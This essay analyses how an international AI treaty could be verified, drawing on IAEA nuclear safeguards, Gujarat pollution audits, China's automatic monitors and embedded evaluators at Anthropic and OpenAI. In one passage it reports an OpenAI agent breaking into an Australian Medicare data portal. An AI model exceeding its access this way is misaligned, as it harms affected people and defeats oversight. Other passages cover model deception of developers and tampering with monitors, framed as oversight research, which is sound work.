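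Individual cases give mixed evidence. In January 2025 the FTC accused the web hosting company GoDaddy of poor data security and of falsely claiming to comply with Privacy Shield. It completed the settlement in May, after Trump dismissed the commission's Democratic members, so the dismissals did not stop that case. But in August FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy to satisfy European or British rules could break American law. The warning fit the administration's hostility to European regulation of American companies, though he may have held that view himself.

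In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) think presidential priorities could affect which cases the FTC brings and how it settles them. They also expect state attorneys general, who enforce state privacy laws, to become more active if the FTC's priorities shift. A treaty partner would worry most about selective leniency. The agency could spare a company that the president favours but keep pursuing small ones, so its total number of cases might not fall.

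### The reluctance to suspend

The European Commission must monitor American law continuously, and it can suspend, amend or repeal its decision. Dvoretzky and colleagues think repeal is unlikely, because the Commission has repeatedly approved transfers to the United States despite objections from regulators, campaigners and the Court of Justice. Wilson Sonsini also considers suspension or repeal unlikely in the current geopolitical context. Suspension would also hurt European companies that depend on American cloud services. The Commission therefore has good reasons to prolong its assessment for as long as it can.

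A regulator can thus lose its promised independence without anyone in its government intending to break an agreement. Trump dismissed the commissioners for domestic reasons, and the Supreme Court was interpreting the American constitution. An AI treaty that only required each party to have an independent regulator could fail in the same way. If one party's regulator lost its independence, the other members might be just as reluctant to suspend the treaty, especially if they feared that suspension would free that country's developers from all limits.

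EU courts can annul an adequacy decision against the European Commission's wishes, and a private citizen can start that process. Both earlier EU-US data agreements ended this way, although Safe Harbour lasted 15 years first. An AI treaty would probably lack such a check, but its drafters could agree in advance on a milder response than suspension. For example, if a regulator lost its legal protection, international inspectors could automatically gain the right to visit that country's data centres more often. The other parties would then not have to choose between ending the treaty and doing nothing.

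## How does nuclear inspection work where the national authority is not independent?

Nuclear inspection can work without an independent national authority if the government lets international inspectors in and they take their own measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the UN, sends its own staff to measure uranium and plutonium, often in countries whose nuclear authority answers to the government that built the plants. The EU-US privacy framework has no inspectors of its own, so Europeans have to trust American agencies.

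These visits are part of safeguards, which check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safety regulation is a separate system that aims to prevent accidents. In that system, the national regulator does almost all the work and foreign experts come mostly by invitation, so a regulator that lacks independence can do much more harm than it can in safeguards.

### How the IAEA checks a country's accounts

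Countries without nuclear weapons that join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement. Nearly all of these agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Under these agreements, the country accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities.

Each plant operator records how much uranium or plutonium arrives, leaves and stays in stock. The national authority turns these records into reports for the IAEA. Paragraph 7 requires every country to keep such an accounting system. The model text doesn't bar ministers from interfering in it, but it entitles the IAEA to verify the system's findings through "independent measurements and observations".

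Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records, count and weigh containers, take samples for laboratories and check the operator's instruments. They also install cameras and put seals on containers. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but can't prevent it. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, an operator might hide missing material by borrowing some from another plant for the day of an inspection, or by putting dummy fuel in its place. The IAEA can therefore make some visits unannounced, although it normally gives notice of between a day and a week.

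Under paragraph 31, the IAEA must "make full use" of the national system and avoid repeating its work unnecessarily. Paragraph 81 lists the criteria for deciding how often and how thoroughly to inspect. One is how effective the national system is, including whether plant operators are "functionally independent" of it. This criterion covers only independence from industry, so an authority could take orders from the prime minister and still do well on it, as long as plant managers don't run the authority. Where the state also owns the plants, the distinction between industry and government may not mean much.

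The IAEA has found that national systems differ widely in effectiveness. A country with a poor system can still take part, but the IAEA has reason to inspect it more, up to a ceiling. For a reactor, the ceiling on routine inspection is a sixth of a person-year. An AI treaty could work the same way, with more visits to data centres wherever a regulator's figures proved unreliable, and without anyone first having to accuse the regulator of bad faith.

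The host country keeps considerable control. It can reject individual inspectors and have its officials accompany those it accepts. On routine visits, inspectors may enter only agreed "strategic points". Paragraph 14 lets a government take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than weapons, such as submarine reactors, without revealing classified details.

### A small material balance

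The accounting rests on a simple sum. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the stock they find at the end. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 100 kg. It adds 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg, so it should have 200 kg left. Inspectors measure 194 kg, which leaves 6 kg unaccounted for.

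A gap of 6 kg is normal for this type of plant, although it sounds alarming because the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Nobody can measure plutonium perfectly while it passes through tanks and pipes, and the glossary gives an expected error of 1% for such plants, or about 10 kg on the year's 1,000 kg.

The same error can hide a diversion. If the IAEA sets its alarm so that a plant that diverted nothing would trigger it only one year in twenty, the alarm goes off when about 16 kg appears to be missing. A plant that diverted 8 kg would then trigger it only about 20% of the time. For accounting alone to catch a diversion 95% of the time, about 33 kg would have to be missing, which is enough for four bombs.

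Measuring more often helps, because the plant handles much less plutonium in a month. The error might then shrink to 1 or 2 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. A plant that removed a little each month would still be hard to catch, so inspectors also need seals and cameras. Finished reactor fuel is much easier to check, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies and none should be missing.

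The North Korean case shows that independent measurement can expose a government's false declaration without any of its officials having to contradict it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked in 1993 to inspect two sites that probably held nuclear waste, North Korea refused, and the IAEA could only report the refusal to the UN Security Council.

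### Iraq's undeclared programme

Inspectors can confirm that a state's nuclear accounts balance and still miss material that was never recorded in them. Iraq had a full safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited the declared material at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider rights.

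The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what governments declared. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, certain research, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can ask to enter other buildings on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and to wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

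The additional protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have brought one into force, but some with important nuclear programmes have not. The IAEA (2025) drew a conclusion about 175 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards in 2024. According to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*, the agency confirmed for only 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. It reserves that stronger finding for countries with both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For many of the others, it could report only that it had found no problem with the declared material.

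A treaty that let inspectors check only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. Inspectors could examine the declaration of the company that understated its chip use, but if a government trained a model at an undeclared site, neither they nor the national regulator would have anything to check.

### Iran and the host's consent

Iran's nuclear authority has no independence. The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran runs the country's uranium enrichment, and its head is a vice-president. IAEA inspectors could still track the declared programme closely enough to estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg. That stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb.

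Inspectors have not verified this stock since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran continued to admit them to undamaged facilities for a while. After the second war began in February 2026, they stopped all work in the country and have since returned only to the Bushehr power plant. By June 2026, they had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, according to the IAEA director general's statement to the board (2026). If they return to those sites, they will have to establish what is there without an unbroken record of where it has been.

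Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes an even larger gap. Shortly before the 2025 strikes, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president threatened further attacks. It also worried that information about its programme might leak, particularly since the United States was offering up to $20 million for it. These fears have a real basis, because a list of what is stored where could help an attacker, but they also give a government that may want to hide its uranium a useful excuse for limiting inspections.

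Iran's legal position looks weak. Under the model text, an agreement stays in force as long as the country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with no exception for war. The IAEA says that Iran cannot suspend its agreement "under any circumstances" (Dawn, *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume*, 2026). In October its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). These demands had not reopened the bombed sites to inspectors by then. The IAEA's board can demand access and report a refusal to the Security Council, but it cannot force entry.

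Iran is also a warning about treaties that combine inspection with military threats. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft AI treaty would allow strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. A government that expected inspectors' reports to guide those strikes would have a strong reason to keep the inspectors out.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina deal differently with the limited independence of their national authorities. Both had secretive nuclear programmes, and each distrusted the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to check that both used nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones (Marzo, 2025).

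ABACC has only a small permanent staff. It draws its inspectors from a list of about 50 people from each country (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, *Three Decades of ABACC*, 2024). In 2023 it made about 167 inspections and visits, covering 76 facilities. Its inspectors applied or replaced 862 seals, used 39 cameras and took 55 wipe samples.

An Argentine inspector in Brazil may well depend on the Argentine government for their career. But that government wants to know what Brazil is doing, so the inspector has little reason to overlook a violation. ABACC thus relies on the two countries' opposing interests rather than on the independence that other systems rely on. The same approach could suit the United States and China, since both have engineers who can read training logs and a strong reason to check the other side's carefully.

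If inspectors find an unexplained discrepancy, ABACC's secretariat reports it to a commission with two members from each country. The commission informs the governments, and the one at fault must correct the problem. Two governments that both wanted to cheat could in theory protect each other. Partly to reassure other countries, Brazil and Argentina signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in December 1991, under which the IAEA takes its own measurements and reaches its own conclusions. The two agencies work jointly where they can to avoid duplicating work.

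For most of this time Brazil's national authority had a conflict of interest, because the National Nuclear Energy Commission had both regulated and promoted nuclear energy since its foundation in 1956. Parliament created a separate safety authority in 2021, after some three decades of pressure from the IAEA and Brazil's own audit court, according to GESEL's *Energia Nuclear Necessidade de Agencia Reguladora* (2023). Mutual inspection began before that reform.

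Gonzalez and colleagues, who work for ABACC, call the system a success. The IAEA's separate checks support that judgment, and the system is still running. ABACC trained ten new Argentine inspectors in October and met the IAEA and both national authorities in Rio de Janeiro in November (ABACC, 2026). But Argentina and Brazil were probably an easier case than the United States and China would be. Both South American countries had returned to civilian rule in the 1980s, and neither had built a bomb or stood to gain much from one.

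In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed to keep the centrifuges hidden but let inspectors check the uranium going in and out. AI companies would probably demand a similar arrangement for their models and training methods.

### Safety regulation and Fukushima

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety relies much more heavily on national regulators. Under Article 8, each country must give its regulator enough authority, skilled staff and money. It must also ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not cover appointments, dismissal or instructions from ministers.

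Even what counts as separation is open to interpretation. According to *Contextualização Autoridade Nacional de Segurança Nuclear* (2023), Brazil's energy ministry held that one institution could do both jobs if it carried them out independently of each other. Brazil kept its old arrangement on that basis for almost 25 years after ratifying the convention.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety creates no inspectorate. Governments write national reports and question one another about them at review meetings, normally every three years. The 2020 meeting was delayed until March 2023 and combined with the next one. Brazil prepared its *Ninth National Report of Brazil* (2022) for that combined meeting. A government can also invite the IAEA to send foreign regulators to review its own. Neither kind of review carries a penalty. Both can spread good practice among regulators that want to improve, but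 they depend heavily on what the country chooses to show.

Japan had belonged to the convention for well over a decade when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power plant in March 2011. Japan's nuclear safety regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2007 an IAEA review team had judged the regulator effectively independent of the ministry's energy branch, and only suggested that the law could make this clearer.

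In 2012, however, an investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tepco. By 2006 both Tepco and the regulator knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, which the plant needed for cooling. The regulator didn't make Tepco fix this. The commission described regulatory capture, in which the company knew far more than the officials supervising it and used that advantage to delay or weaken new rules.

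A more independent regulator would have had less reason to accept years of delay, though it might still not have ordered a higher sea wall, because Tepco disputed the estimates of how large a tsunami could be. In 2012 Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners serve fixed terms and need parliament's approval. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, its first refusal under the new rules.

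Deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release is much more like judging whether Tepco's sea wall was high enough than like weighing a plutonium container. It requires judgement about unlikely disasters, and the company usually knows the most. Even if international measurement of computing power were excellent, an AI treaty could still depend on a captured regulator to decide whether a test was good enough.

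### Is China's civil nuclear sector a model?

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* proposes China's civil nuclear sector as a model because its Party-led authorities work alongside international inspectors. They do, but the inspectors see very little of the sector. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it doesn't have to accept safeguards, but it does so under a voluntary agreement in force since 1989.

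Under such an agreement the government lists facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The government can also withdraw material from safeguards as the agreement allows. The IAEA's past choices in China, which now runs about 60 power reactors, have included a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reported that the IAEA's 2024 conclusion about the five countries covered only "selected facilities". Because these countries may legally have nuclear weapons, the inspectors aren't looking for a secret bomb programme.

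China's example is therefore no evidence that inspectors could catch a violation by the Chinese state. The American agreement is no better evidence for the United States, because Washington excludes sites that matter to national security. The two leading AI powers have never accepted the full nuclear safeguards they expect of others, but both have accepted intrusive inspection under other treaties. Soviet inspectors continuously monitored a factory in Utah under a 1987 missile treaty, and both China and the United States admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

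China's nuclear sector is a more useful example for safety. Under Article 6 of the *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China*, one department supervises safety while others manage the nuclear industry and energy. The safety regulator belongs to the environment ministry, which doesn't build power plants. This is formally a clearer separation than Japan had before Fukushima or Brazil had until 2021, although the regulator has no protection from the Chinese leadership.

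The more obvious weakness of China's nuclear regulator has been a lack of capacity. Von Hippel and Williams describe provincial authorities that, together with state-owned companies, promote nuclear plants for local growth, while oversight agencies have lagged behind. In July 2025, an IAEA team of 24 experts spent 12 days reviewing the regulator at the government's request. The IAEA said afterwards that staffing needed to keep up with the fast-growing industry, and encouraged improvements to rules on inspections and emergency planning. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* also mentions a shortage of staff.

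Still, no serious accident at a Chinese power reactor has become public, and after Fukushima the government stopped approving new plants for over a year while it checked existing ones. The leadership had good reason to be strict, because a disaster would have harmed China first. It may be less strict about an AI model whose risks fall largely on other countries.

### Why computation is harder to account for

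AI chips are in some ways easier to track than plutonium. They are separate items, like fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count them and expect none to be missing. Finding out what the chips have computed is harder.

The company in the earlier example declared 35% chip use over its 29-day training run when the true figure was 40%, so it concealed 5% of its capacity. In the plutonium plant, 5% of the year's material would be 50 kg, and a gap that large would set off an alarm because it is five times the normal measurement error. The AI company, by contrast, can say that the chips were idle. Computation leaves no stock for inspectors to weigh at the end of the month, so they need records made during the training run or technical checks on the chips.

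A trained model is also easy to copy. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal it, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant's stock 8 kg short.

Physical traces also help less in inspecting AI than in inspecting nuclear activity. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors may find years later, and the degree of enrichment indicates what the uranium could be used for. Inspectors can detect a data centre by its heat and electricity use, but these look much the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and the chips are identical in both cases.

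AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA estimates that a country would need one to three weeks to turn highly enriched uranium compounds into metal parts for a bomb, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Checking highly enriched uranium monthly and low-enriched uranium less often therefore gives a reasonable chance of a warning. A company could finish the 29-day training run between two monthly visits and put the model online the same day.

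The amount of computation that matters also keeps changing. The IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium as its benchmark for decades because the physics doesn't change. But better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a threshold of 10^26 operations that catches every dangerous model today could miss some in a few years. Someone would have to keep lowering it, and governments with leading AI companies would have a say in that.

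## Can auditors and automatic monitors make up for a regulator that looks away?

Auditors and automatic monitors can help a great deal if a regulator lacks reliable information, but not if it has that information and refuses to act. The best evidence comes from pollution control in India and China, where researchers could check official figures against other sources. In both countries, the people who reported pollution had reasons to understate it, and changing how they worked led them to report it much more honestly. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to let outside evaluators work in their offices, though largely on the companies' own terms.

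### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the high court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered yearly environmental audits of the most polluting plants, because government inspections weren't working. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and sent the readings to the state's pollution control board. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught cheating could lose its certificate.

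These rules did little good because a plant could still choose a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

The researchers and the board tested a different system on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

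- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) whatever they reported, which covered a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
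- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The changes reinforce one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if auditors were not assigned at random.

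The colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without being suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

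The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which also risked the harshest penalties, since the board reserved these for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off electricity or water to about one plant in ten.

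The board hardly read the audits because it thought them worthless, but it punished plants when it had evidence, so it wasn't really a regulator that looked away. If it had wanted to protect the textile industry, it could have ignored accurate reports as easily as false ones.

The researchers couldn't tell how much each change contributed, because the plants received them all together, but they found some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. In a parallel experiment, they roughly doubled inspections at some plants, and average pollution hardly changed, apparently because officials had already been visiting the worst offenders. A treaty that only required more inspections might also have little effect. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors more widely in 2015.

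### China's automatic monitors

Local officials in China once had a strong reason to tamper with air pollution figures, because their superiors judged them partly on the results. From 2012 the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent their readings straight to Beijing.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the date of each switch to automatic monitoring to detect earlier cheating. A city's air shouldn't suddenly get dirtier on the day it automates its monitors, so if reported pollution jumps that day, the earlier figures were probably too low. The researchers made 654 of these before-and-after comparisons, using a method called regression discontinuity. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose 35% immediately and stayed higher.

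An earlier version of *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* reports more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, a pattern that is hard to explain if the new instruments simply measure differently from the old ones. A few dishonest mayors can't account for the jump. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that the estimated jump was positive in more than 70% of cities, although it was statistically clear in only 33 of them.

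Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, so the false figures had probably left people less protected than they wanted to be. The comparisons don't show whether automation itself made the air cleaner.

Automatic monitors can also be fooled. In 2016, officials in Xi'an got into air-quality monitoring stations and stuffed cotton gauze into the intakes, so that the gauze filtered the air before the instruments measured it. A court jailed several of them the following year. An instrument that measured the activity of AI chips would need protection from similar tampering by people with access to it.

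### Beijing's inspection teams

A mayor can leave a factory open even when the pollution readings are accurate. In late 2015 Beijing began sending central inspection teams to the provinces, starting with Hebei, and by the end of 2017 they had visited every province on the mainland. A team led by a senior official usually stayed about a month, took complaints from the public and investigated local Party leaders as well as polluters. The authorities disciplined around 18,000 officials in the first round, and under that pressure few officials could safely protect a local company.

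The inspections' effects often faded. Karplus and Wu's *Dynamic responses of SO2 pollution to China's environmental inspections* (2023) found that sulphur dioxide pollution from coal power plants fell during the inspections and rebounded after the teams left. Researchers disagree about how long the benefits lasted for other pollutants and in other places, partly because Beijing was running several other clean-air campaigns at the same time. The government sent teams back for follow-up visits and in 2019 made the inspections a permanent system.

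A month of compliance by an AI developer may achieve very little, because the developer can start the forbidden training run when the inspectors leave. Air pollution is different, because a month of cleaner air is worth having even if the pollution returns.

### Which of these conditions would an AI treaty have?

Both reforms had the backing of an authority that wanted accurate information. In Gujarat it was the pollution board, and in China it was the central government. Under an AI treaty, a host state that wants its companies to comply could play the same role and use auditors to bypass a captured regulator or a city government that protects local companies. If the state itself is cheating, the backing has to come from outside the country.

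The reforms also dealt with quantities that instruments can measure, such as particle pollution. Computation is similar, since any two engineers with honest records would agree on whether a threshold of 10^26 operations had been crossed. How much a model can help with a cyberattack is more a matter of judgement, and a bonus for matching the second evaluator could just teach the first to guess what the second would conclude.

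An AI model might be easier to recheck than a chimney's emissions. Emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team can test the same model the first team tested.

The small number of AI developers is a bigger difficulty. In Gujarat an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports, and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, its chance of escaping every recheck was 0.8^15, or about 4%. At the same recheck rate, an evaluator that falsified one report on one AI company would have an 80% chance of escaping. With so few developers, a treaty body could recheck every report on a frontier model, and probably should. Assigning evaluators at random would also help less if only a handful of organisations could do the work and most already had ties to the companies.

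### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let an outside team work inside the company with employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, started work there in October and that the company cannot veto what they publish. They have company equipment and can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

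The company chose the evaluator but doesn't pay it. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It secured around $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably keep operating after a dispute with any one developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company.

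In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version under this arrangement, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement wasn't false, but the estimate, like many of the readings in Gujarat, fell just below a conspicuous threshold.

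However, readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers progress faster. That is a fair concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. But a foreign government that distrusted METR or Anthropic could not test those conclusions.

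Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Gyges also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and doubts that they would meet the legal standards of independence for accountants. His conclusion that METR can't be a meaningful check seems too strong after the correction in November, but he is right that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

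OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, on narrower terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). One critic, Sydney Von Arx, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

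The four organisations have quite different jobs:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.
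- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of Transluce's assessment in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for further access. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may publicly list the requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. But Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a treaty restricting training would most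 need to cover.

The table compares two of these arrangements with the audits in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor?** | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the staff |
| **Who pays?** | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | METR's own funders | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs |
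| **Who repeats the measurements?** | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody announced | Nobody announced |
| **Does a government body receive the findings directly?** | Yes | Yes | Not under the published terms | Not under the published terms |

AI evaluators have handled the problem of payment better than the old auditors in Gujarat did. But the companies still choose them, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited next year has some reason to soften its criticism. The findings also don't go to a body that could punish anyone. METR helps the European AI Office with technical questions and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, but its confidentiality policy restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, so it can't simply tell a regulator what it found.

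An AI treaty could adopt Gujarat's approach with few changes. A treaty body could assign evaluators to developers, pay the evaluators from a levy on all developers, have a second team repeat the important tests, and receive the unredacted report in confidence. Developers could keep trade secrets out of the public version. They would most resist sharing the unredacted report, especially if officials from a rival country worked for the treaty body.

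### Incident reports and California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they know most about the risks, while public bodies gain the means to check what the companies say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

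Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include, for example, cases where losing control of a model leads to injury or death, and cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe markedly more likely. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is very little for companies of this size. The Carnegie report recommends ensuring that governments get enough information about serious incidents.

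An Australian case illustrates the gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Some of the delay may have come from late detection, which a reporting deadline wouldn't fix if it runs from discovery. But SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report at all, since nobody seems to have been hurt, and any report would have gone to California's emergency office, not the Australian government.

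A treaty could set a deadline for companies to tell the affected country directly. This modest and useful rule wouldn't depend on the American regulator's independence, provided that companies had a reason to obey it. The host government would still have to penalize a company that kept quiet.

### Could an insider report to a foreign body?

Employees may be the only people who know that a declaration is false. In the earlier example, the engineers who ran the training would know that the company had understated its chip use.

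SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to investigate, and large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Embedded evaluators probably don't qualify under SB 53, because the developer doesn't employ them.

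Company policies have the same national limits. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) states that employees may report to government agencies, and the four it names are all American. It also promises protection from retaliation for concerns raised in good faith. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees in the autumn, whatever its reasons, is unlikely to have encouraged others to speak up.

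An American who reported to a foreign government or an international inspectorate would take a much greater risk. Federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who disclose them to foreign officials. Passing on a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can mean up to 15 years in prison. Sharing technical data with foreigners may also require an export licence. If the model was military, the information would probably be classified, and the employee could be prosecuted for espionage.

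Chinese law is harsher and less predictable. Giving state secrets or intelligence to an organisation abroad can lead to life imprisonment in serious cases. Since 2023 the counter-espionage law has also covered other documents and data that concern national security and interests, and the authorities could easily treat a leading AI company's training logs as such data.

The European Union comes closest to letting people report violations to a body outside their national government. Since August 2026 its whistleblower rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act, and an employee in Paris can report to the AI Office without involving any French agency. But the rules don't override national protection of classified information, so they help little with violations by a state.

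A treaty could require every party to make it legal to report violations to the inspectorate. The physicist Joseph Rotblat and others proposed this for nuclear disarmament and called it societal verification. It could work for violations by companies, and an employee might not have to reveal any secrets, because it could be enough to tell inspectors with a right of access which declaration is false and which log to request.

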